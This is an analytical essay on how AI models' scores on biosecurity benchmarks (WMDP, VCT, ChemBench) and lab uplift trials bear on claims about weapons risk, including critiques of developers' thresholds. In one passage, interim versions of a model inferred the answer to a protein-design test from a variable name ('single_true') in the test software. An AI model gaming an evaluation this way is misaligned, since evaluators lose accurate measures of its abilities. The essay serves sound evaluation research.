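Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) created the question set in *The WMDP Benchmark* for a different purpose. They wanted to test *unlearning*, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. They needed questions that a model would fail once the knowledge was gone and that were safe to publish, so specialists wrote four-option questions on topics close to the dangerous material and removed anything sensitive.

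This raises the doubt that the published questions are too harmless to measure hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues had removed 122 sensitive questions from the biology part. They tested two openly available models on these private questions, before and after unlearning, and each time the models scored about the same as on the public ones. So WMDP scores seem to track knowledge of more dangerous facts, at least when both tests are multiple choice.

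Li and colleagues warned, however, that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

The expert baseline on WMDP's biology questions is about 60%, and AI Frontiers reported that o1 scored around 87%. But much weaker models had already beaten the experts. Zephyr-7B, which was small even for its time, scored 65.5% on an early version of the questions before Li and colleagues applied unlearning to it. Hardly anyone would have argued that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Beating the experts on WMDP is therefore very weak evidence that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

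Part of the reason is that many of the questions contain clues. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. Options such as "All of the above" were right most of the time. In the same study, a very small Google model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and it did so for 39 of them even without seeing the question.

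*Deep Ignorance* (2025) repeated this kind of check with three models. From the options alone, all three correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 biology questions (32%). If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because one of the three models had a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out.

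A test-taker who got those 405 right and guessed at the other 868 would score about 49%, only 11 points below the experts. That doesn't prove that a model could score 49% without any knowledge of biology, because answering without the question can take real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways of doing it, using an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it might use its knowledge that the other three do not decompose to infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for the right reason.

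Some of the 405 questions probably belong in each group. People can use the clues too, since choosing the longest option is an old exam trick, so the clues don't necessarily exaggerate a model's lead over the experts, but they do make both scores a worse measure of biological knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version, which would be a better choice for a critic who wants to cite WMDP.

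### Does a chemistry score say less?

WMDP's 408 chemistry questions cover the stages of a chemical attack, from obtaining materials to using the weapon. In Reed and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the human experts on these questions or within the margin of error. Ho and Berg already considered WMDP largely saturated in June 2025, meaning scores had little room left to rise.

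ChemBench, published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, is a broader test of chemical knowledge and reasoning that was not designed around weapons. Its developers found that the best models outscored, on average, the best chemists in their study. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that test-takers can often eliminate wrong options without any chemical reasoning, since most of the set's 2,634 questions are multiple choice. It also reports that o1, a reasoning model, scored 64%, only slightly above the 61% scored by GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The small gap may mean that the test measures recall more than problem-solving. Current models presumably score higher than either.

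Not everyone accepts that models have overtaken chemists. *ChemInsight* (2026), a newer set of chemistry tests, describes models as weaker in chemistry than in history or programming and still behind human experts. Eight of the latest reasoning models did poorly on its questions. The statement about experts relies on work from 2025, so it may be out of date. Still, the disagreement shows that whether models beat the experts at chemistry can depend on the question set.

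Even a clear win in chemistry would probably be weaker evidence of weapons risk than a win on VCT. Li and colleagues note that someone making a chemical weapon would mostly have to work outside a regulated laboratory and without the usual suppliers, which makes delicate reactions much harder. Better answers from a model do not provide the starting materials or equipment, and they only partly reduce the maker's risk of being poisoned. Quantity also matters, because a chemical does not multiply after release as a virus can.

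Virology also has physical barriers, since it needs its own laboratories and materials. The two fields' barriers differ only in degree, and that difference may be smaller than the one between their tests. VCT's questions are about what to do when practical work goes wrong. Neither chemistry set concentrates on that, so both leave a chemist's tacit knowledge largely untested. A chemistry test built like VCT could considerably narrow the gap between what high scores show in the two fields.

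Li and colleagues did not try unlearning on WMDP's chemistry part because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general abilities. If hazardous chemistry is hard to separate from ordinary chemistry, a model may score well on it mainly because it is good at chemistry in general.

Laboratory trials could settle some of this, but there seem to be no published trials that measure uplift in chemistry, only in biology. Developers' own tests don't supply the missing chemistry evidence either. OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for chemical threats too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. All four of its tests for the High threshold concern biology. An outsider who cites a model's high chemistry score will therefore often find no chemistry result in the developer's argument to compare it with.

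### Errors on the human side

An expert baseline depends on the answer key as well as on the experts. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the answers its virologists had provided, and some of those answers may be wrong. If a tenth of the answers in a key were wrong, someone who knew everything would score no more than 90%. Errors in the key can also favour a model over experts, because a model that is good at predicting what most virologists think will get credit for repeating their mistakes, while an expert who knows better will lose marks.

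This problem gets worse as models improve. When models scored well below the experts, a model that disagreed with the answer key was nearly always wrong. SecureBio now has to ask how to measure progress on subjects where experts may no longer be a reliable standard.

Leaked questions can raise a model's score without any gain in ability. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have seen its questions and answers in training. But Astra beat the experts on TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's unpublished tests, whose protocols were never online, so leaks cannot account for all of the models' success. Models can also find clues outside the questions. In a protein design test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to predict which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one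 did because a variable name in the test software included "single_true".

A model can answer 322 questions ten times without tiring, while a virologist has to fit them in around a job. Testers work to get a model's best performance, and a fair comparison would require the same effort with people, who would need enough time, their usual tools, and a reward for correct answers. Otherwise the human baseline may be too low, which would make the model look better than it should. Reed and colleagues' checklist for model reports includes how the testers elicited the human performance.

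Baselines also rest on very few people. The 80th percentile of 12 experts is roughly the third-best score, so OpenAI's baseline for TroubleshootingBench could have changed noticeably if one or two of the experts had not taken part.

The comparison also depends on how refusals are counted, since only the model refuses. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper bound, while SecureBio leaves refused questions out. On the Gryphon set, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, which is below the 80% mark, but its score rises to 90% if refusals count as correct. Leaving refused questions out can mislead when a model refuses most of them. Claude Opus 4 had a high corrected score on SecureBio's test about especially dangerous pathogens, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may not have been typical.

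SecureBio publishes its results on a public dashboard and runs every model there with identical settings. This makes comparisons between models more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in comparing models with people.

### Which score says most about practical help?

Of the published results, the multiple-response score on VCT best supports the idea that a model could help someone in a laboratory. The questions come from real difficulties in lab work, a web search will not answer them, and guessing rarely works. The virologists also answered questions in their own specialties, so outscoring them is more impressive than outscoring the experts on WMDP. The most useful way to report the result is to compare the model with the virologists on matched questions and, now that the percentile has reached its maximum, to include the raw score.

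TroubleshootingBench requires written answers, which makes it closer than VCT to a real request for help. A person with a failed experiment does not have a list of statements that includes the solution. But outsiders cannot run OpenAI's private test, and its baseline comes from a third as many experts as VCT's. SecureBio's VCT questions can also be asked in open-ended form. If virologists answered under the same conditions, a high score on that version would be better evidence than anything outsiders can now cite.

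A commentary in AI Frontiers read more into the comparison with experts. It argued that only a few hundred people had come out of the top virology programmes, that AI models could make the same skills available to hundreds of millions, and that the risk of a deliberate release therefore grows by orders of magnitude. It also complained that companies were setting their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, who has the skills to cause serious harm, might count as "not concerning enough" because today's models score better.

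The oddity in that complaint is real, but it can be explained another way. Everyone in SecureBio's expert group had been trained in virology before taking the test. A virologist who scores 22% can still grow a virus, because that ability comes from years of practice and the test samples only a small part of it. A model that scores 58% has the part the test samples but may have little of the rest, and the person using the model doesn't acquire the rest by reading its answers. So a model doesn't become dangerous just by matching the score of a dangerous virologist, and its lead over the virologists doesn't measure how much it could help a beginner.

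SecureBio makes a more modest argument that is harder to dismiss. It accepts that a beginner may not know enough to ask such detailed questions. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner to the point where the work goes wrong, and that VCT consists of the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. If that is right, a model with a high score removes one obstacle, the lack of an expert to ask.

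How much that matters depends on the other obstacles. SecureBio's own scientists worked with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with possible harmful uses, but that a person still had to make up for its limits in judgement. In *2025 in Review*, an account of SecureBio's work on AI, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into changes in real-world risk.

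## Do high scores carry over to laboratory work?

To cause harm with a model's answers, a person has to get the right answer out of the model and then make it work by hand. In 2025, two research teams tested these steps separately with roughly the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on VCT. Novices with models did far better at on-screen tasks than novices with only the internet, but in a laboratory the models made no clear difference to whether novices finished the work.

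### From the model's answer to the novice's

A test like VCT gives the model an expert-written question that includes the relevant details and lists the possible answers. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows how much a list can help. She asks readers to name the capital of Laos, first without options and then with London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane to choose from. She also warns that a model's ability to spot errors planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. That person must first describe the failure, and a beginner may not know which details matter.

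Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested how well novices did biology tasks with and without help from models. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments tasks from eight sets, including VCT and LAB-Bench. Some could use several leading models and the internet, while the others had only the internet, with AI search features switched off. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

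Ten people, mostly from fields such as literature, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months. Each alternated between working with and without the models, which reduced the effect of differences in ability between people. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one task each, either with or without the models.

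Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a little more than three times as high.

On VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and about 22% for the virologists. On a test about working with human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, those without scored 10.4%, and experts scored 31.0%. Four of the eight tests had expert baselines, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

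The comparison with experts favors the novices, though, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. SecureBio also removed questions from VCT that a web search could answer, which widened the gap between the novices with models and those without, who had little besides web search to rely on.

The cohorts were also small. Usually only two people attempted each written question, and all the results on those questions depend on how the same ten people worked. Still, novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets, which is hard to attribute to a few unusual participants.

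The models often did better still without the novices. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices using models. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them scored 42.2%. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, perhaps because someone who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one.

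Novices with models clearly outscored the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. But a few participants had found some of the test's questions online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early.

On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than those without (53.4% versus 58.2%). Everyone had received the scientific paper describing the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models with little to add. If they are right, how much a model helps depends on what the novice has already found. However, a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result hard to interpret.

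Earlier studies found much smaller gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain in the accuracy of answers about creating biological threats. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that people wrote with a model and those they wrote without one. The studies used different tasks, so they don't measure a trend, but the newer models do seem to help novices more with written tasks.

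The study compared novices with and without models, so its result gives a developer more reason to worry than a VCT score does. But nobody in the study made anything, and Zhang and colleagues call it an urgent open question whether the result carries over to laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest trial of that step from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked in four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

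Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Their five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together these model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although Active Site used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

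The trial used a harmless stand-in task and came close to measuring both sides of the comparison in OpenAI's High threshold, which no question set does.

Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main outcome as completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models and five without completed all three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
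|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

If the models made no difference, the chance of seeing a gap at least this favourable to them in cell culture (the P value) would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The P value fell below the cutoff among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes one significant result in a subgroup weaker evidence. But the group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so models probably did help with that task.

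Few people finished the harder tasks, so after seeing the results Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that people with AI models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without them. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean succeeding about a quarter less often, to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%.

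Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress further. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend that was not statistically significant. People who get further may be more likely to finish if they have more time, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

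### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A trial can miss a real effect if too few people succeed in either group. When Active Site planned the trial, it assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and two or three more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

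After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated how likely it was to detect smaller effects, given how few people in the internet group had succeeded. The table also applies their figures to the earlier invented example, which starts with a 20% estimate that a model has crossed a threshold. It assumes that a model over the threshold has the effect shown and that a model below it has no effect. If the model has no effect, the trial would report no significant benefit 95% of the time.

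| Effect of models on the odds of success | Success rate with models, if 6.6% succeed without | Chance of detecting the effect | Estimate after "no significant difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 12% | 36% | 14% |
| Tripled | 17% | 73% | 7% |

If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times out of three. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, and it lowers the estimate from 20% to 14%. The imaginary trial in the earlier example was much better at detecting an effect, so a negative result there lowered the estimate to 3%. The actual counts are slightly stronger evidence against a doubling than these figures suggest, because the group with models did a little worse than the other group.

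The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised the odds of finishing by a factor of 4.16, as they did the odds of a right answer in the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 23% of the group with models, or 17 or 18 people, would have finished. Only four did. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift estimates directly across written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work, and the two studies set very different tasks. But the calculation shows that the large gain on screen did not lead to an equally large gain in finished laboratory work.

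The trial's results fit anything from a slight handicap to a moderate benefit for novices who used models. The trial was large enough to be informative, but a developer can't fairly cite it as proof that models gave novices no uplift. No developer has said whether it would count a 1.4-fold improvement at a typical task as "meaningful" assistance.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models.

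| Forecast of success at the core tasks (median) | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even about how novices would do without models. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for someone who has never done it. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups of forecasters could also be partly due to chance.

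The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This drop was fairly small given how wrong most of them had been about the trial, which suggests they saw novices' laboratory skill as only one part of the risk.

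A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results more favorable to the models, but it is weaker evidence. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet.

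With groups this small, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large for the models about a quarter of the time, assuming the same four people would have succeeded whichever group they were in. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. After second attempts, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's final total as three of five, but the attempts it describes include only two successes.

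Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to measure uplift well, since people without a model could mostly complete it. Active Site had the opposite problem. Its set of tasks was so hard that hardly anyone finished it. To measure a moderate effect, a trial would need tasks of intermediate difficulty or many more participants.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Models that could outscore almost every virologist did not enable many more novices to complete the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest two broad explanations, which could both be true: question sets may overstate how useful a model is to a beginner, and beginners may not use the model as effectively as they could.

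The first explanation is that experts write the questions. An expert can tell when an answer is wrong and knows what to ask next, while a novice may follow bad advice for days. The participants' opinions fit this account. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

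There is also some evidence that poor elicitation affected the result. Everyone had four hours of training in using models, but 40% of those in the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, even though much of the work involved judging things by eye. Some hardly used the models at all. But people who used them more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so it is doubtful that more use alone would have changed the result, though better questions might have.

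Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning. In this task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and a method for joining them, then join them in the laboratory. Choosing the fragments and method takes no manual skill, so a model should have been able to help a great deal.

In the original figures, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. It therefore seemed that most of them had known what to do but failed in the lab.

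Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found a different pattern. Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, but some then used the wrong ones (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of fragments, and another four had the right fragments but the wrong method.

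That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This raises the success rate at the hands-on stage to 41%, from 21% when all 56 people were counted. Much of what had looked like clumsiness was bad planning, and the transcripts showed that the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

The 41% success rate among the 29 people with a workable plan may overstate how well people with bad plans would have done if they had been given good ones, because those who recognised the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even among those 29, 17 failed, so the manual work was not easy.

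The models' errors also don't explain why the group with models failed to get ahead unless the internet group made such errors no more often. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although Rodriguez and colleagues showed that this measure is misleading. The most likely reading is that models gave little net help with a decision where good advice could have put people well ahead.

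Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. Badly written prompts had also affected the older models much more. This may explain part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results, because a novice's message may leave out a crucial detail that a test question would include. A model that handles poor questions better could be much more useful to novices even if its VCT score hardly changed.

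SecureBio develops VCT and has an interest in showing that such tests matter, which could affect the parts of the reanalysis that depend on judgement. The count of wrong fragments comes from participants' own notebooks and can be checked against a right answer. The inference from that count to greater uplift with newer models is a prediction, which Rodriguez and colleagues present as something future trials could find.

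### Is tacit knowledge a strong barrier?

People who doubt that a model could make a novice dangerous often point to tacit knowledge. A model can describe what healthy cells look like, but it takes practice to notice when something is wrong with them, and more practice to avoid contaminating them. Romero-Severson and colleagues think lack of skill is often a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge for an untrained person in biology. Chan and colleagues conclude from the laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers.

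Models have also made mistakes about the equipment in front of the user. While the Los Alamos team was designing its study, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 with text seemed to solve that problem, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

SecureBio's scientists argue that the barrier is much weaker than people assume. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to using one term for everything from measuring a liquid to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They arrange the skills by how long they take to learn:

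| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new kinds of failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a barrier for novices. But they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the foundational skills, that training materials for these skills are easy to find, and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, including some in high school, take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological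 systems.

Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, and someone planning an attack alone would have neither. Active Site's trial is better evidence for Jia and colleagues' argument because its participants had no teacher. More than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

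The best evidence on the other side comes from the same trial, in which about 94% of participants did not complete the three core tasks. They had at most 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Jia and colleagues expect some of the skills to take months, so the low success rate doesn't contradict them. It does show that a beginner is unlikely to complete the tasks quickly, even with the equipment and materials supplied.

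Neither side's evidence settles how a determined person would do over a year. The recount of the cloning task weakens the case that laboratory work is a strong barrier, because it reclassifies 27 laboratory failures as planning failures. But it also shows that more than half of the people with a workable plan could not carry it out in the time available.

This dispute affects how much a high test score matters. If a lack of manual skill holds novices back, a model that gives better answers will not help them much, and scores can keep rising without more people succeeding. If novices can learn the manual skills in a few months, their success will depend more on knowing what to do and how to recover from failure, which is the kind of knowledge VCT tests.

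However, a weak barrier does not necessarily mean more uplift. If people could easily learn basic skills from videos and manuals, and nothing else stopped them, they could succeed without a model. The danger would be greater than many people believe, but the model would be responsible for less of it. To show that a model had crossed an uplift threshold, SecureBio would also have to show that novices get stuck on something the model can fix. The planning errors in the cloning task are a good candidate.

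Laboratory robots might eventually let people avoid some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot successfully assembled DNA using instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. DNA assembly is one part of a workflow, and a person still needs the robot, the materials and a way to detect errors. But as these robots become more common, trials in which everyone works by hand may become less useful for judging future risks.

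### Can the 2025 trial defend a claim about a 2026 model?

The models in the trial were no longer the best available by the time Active Site published its results in February 2026. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in an account published by METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was still running, and he describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025. Newer models have also scored higher than o3 on VCT.

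Improved scores alone would not show that the trial's result is out of date. o3 had already outscored nearly all the virologists, and that was not enough to help many more novices finish. Rodriguez and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that the result still holds. They found a specific point at which the 2025 models gave novices inadequate help, and then found that 2026 models do better there.

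If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. If the number who completed all three core tasks had also doubled, about eight of the 77 would have finished, or 10%, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too generous to the newer models, because it assumes they would correct every bad plan and that the people they helped would be as capable in the laboratory as those who had planned well anyway. But it leaves out any help the newer models might give with the other two tasks.

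Even on these generous assumptions, most novices would fail. But they would succeed about 1.6 times as often as novices with the internet alone, and a repeat of the trial at the same size would probably not detect the difference. A developer could therefore truthfully report no significant uplift from such a trial even if its model gave novices a moderate advantage.

A trial might also underestimate what a model could do for someone in real life. Righetti points out that participants may take a long time to learn how to use a model well, and that other people may spend months building better tools around it. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. On the other hand, a real novice would face more obstacles than the participants did, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, removed the safety filters,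 and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project.

So the trial can't by itself show that a 2026 model is below the threshold. A developer that cites it needs a reason to think that the new model is no more useful to novices than the models in the trial, and there is now evidence that newer models are more useful for molecular cloning. The developer could take the questions novices asked from the trial's transcripts, put them to its own model, and compare the advice with what the older models gave. If the new advice was no better, the trial's result would still be informative, but if it was much better, the developer would need a new trial or a different argument.

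The trial is still useful in an argument about a newer model. It measured how often novices succeed with only the internet, a rate that was largely guesswork before and should change more slowly than the models do. It also provides a real case in which models outscored nearly all the virologists on VCT but did not greatly increase the laboratory work that novices finished. A critic who infers from a 2026 model's high score that it has crossed a threshold has to explain why that inference is more reliable now. Better planning advice is part of an explanation, but nobody has yet measured how much difference it makes to novices in a laboratory.

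No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on the Active Site trial as the main controlled evidence from a wet lab. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as still to come. Righetti has proposed running such trials regularly.

In their second survey, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their recount, so they may have attributed too many of the failures to lack of manual skill. They had also overestimated the models in their first survey and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on question sets have risen faster than most forecasters expected, but forecasts for laboratory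 work have so far been too high.

A repeat with novices would also leave out people who already have some training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with a basic university education in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. No published wet-lab trial seems to have measured uplift for experienced biologists. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in the cell culture results by prior biology experience, but all of their participants were close to beginners. The 2025 trial therefore provides almost no evidence either way for thresholds that concern trained people, such as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to make something new.

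## What happened when outsiders turned published scores against a claim?

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, before anyone had run a laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's. It rated the model "medium" for biological threats. It said that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace" (OpenAI, 2024).

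OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-4o, "low". If it had rated o1-preview one level higher, as "high", its framework at the time would have barred release unless safeguards brought the rating down. Over the next year, outsiders disputed the claim about o1-preview and similar claims about newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly using scores that the companies had published themselves.

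### Three tests in place of a laboratory study

OpenAI had better evidence about experts than about novices. It asked 44 biologists to compare models' answers with some of the best answers human experts had written using the internet. The biologists judged o1-preview's answer more accurate 72% of the time and easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. These results support the "medium" rating, which was about help to experts. The result on ease fits less well with the claim about novices, who particularly need instructions that are easy to carry out. However, the biologists only read the answers, without trying them.

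The obvious way to test the claim about novices was to have them try the work in a laboratory. OpenAI was developing such a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview before the study was finished. In the meantime, it used two parts of LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, as an "early indicator" of success at laboratory tasks. It also used the private Gryphon Scientific questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. All three tests were multiple choice.

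| Test | o1-preview without safety training | o1-preview with safety training | Human experts, from what was public in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 74.5% | 73.1%; final version 81% | About 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% | 66.7% | No score published |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 36.4% | About 60% |

OpenAI's charts showed scores for near-final versions of the model. OpenAI reported the final version's 81% score only in the text, and gave no scores for that version on the other two tests.

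In October 2024 Luca Righetti checked whether these results supported the claim. Righetti worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, which had funded LAB-Bench, but wrote in a personal capacity. For each test, Righetti asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it.

### Did o1-preview fail any of them?

Righetti considered ProtocolQA fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, partly because it was multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence for OpenAI's claim, but o1-preview had not failed. FutureHouse had reported that experts with access to Google scored about 79%, a figure that OpenAI left out. The final model beat those experts by only about two questions out of 108, so the result is most fairly called a tie. A tie was enough for Righetti's argument, because OpenAI needed the model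 to clearly fail.

The comparison was uneven in both directions. The experts could search the web, and OpenAI did not make clear whether the model could. But OpenAI ran each question 32 times and used the model's most common answer, which usually gives a better score than a single attempt.

The Gryphon questions seemed harder. OpenAI described the answers as obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience, but it published no example questions and no expert score, so Righetti could not tell whether 69% was a good score. Answer keys for difficult tests are often unreliable. On GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had uncontroversially correct answers. In MMLU, another popular test, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. If the Gryphon set had similar problems, 69% might already match an expert's score.

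An average could also hide important differences. Righetti pointed out that a model might score 90% on questions about one pathogen and 40% on another, and being very good at one could be enough to matter. OpenAI said that the version without safety training "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, but its chart showed a difference of 2.4 percentage points. The version with safety training scored the same as GPT-4o.

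Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between the model and the experts. o1-preview scored about halfway between the 20% expected from random guessing and the experts' 60%. But helping a novice might not be as hard as this test. FutureHouse designed it to test whether models could assist professional biologists with new research, and experts using specialised software typically spent 10 to 60 minutes on a question. Some weapons do not require molecular cloning at all, and the cloning needed for some viruses may be simpler than the cloning in the test.

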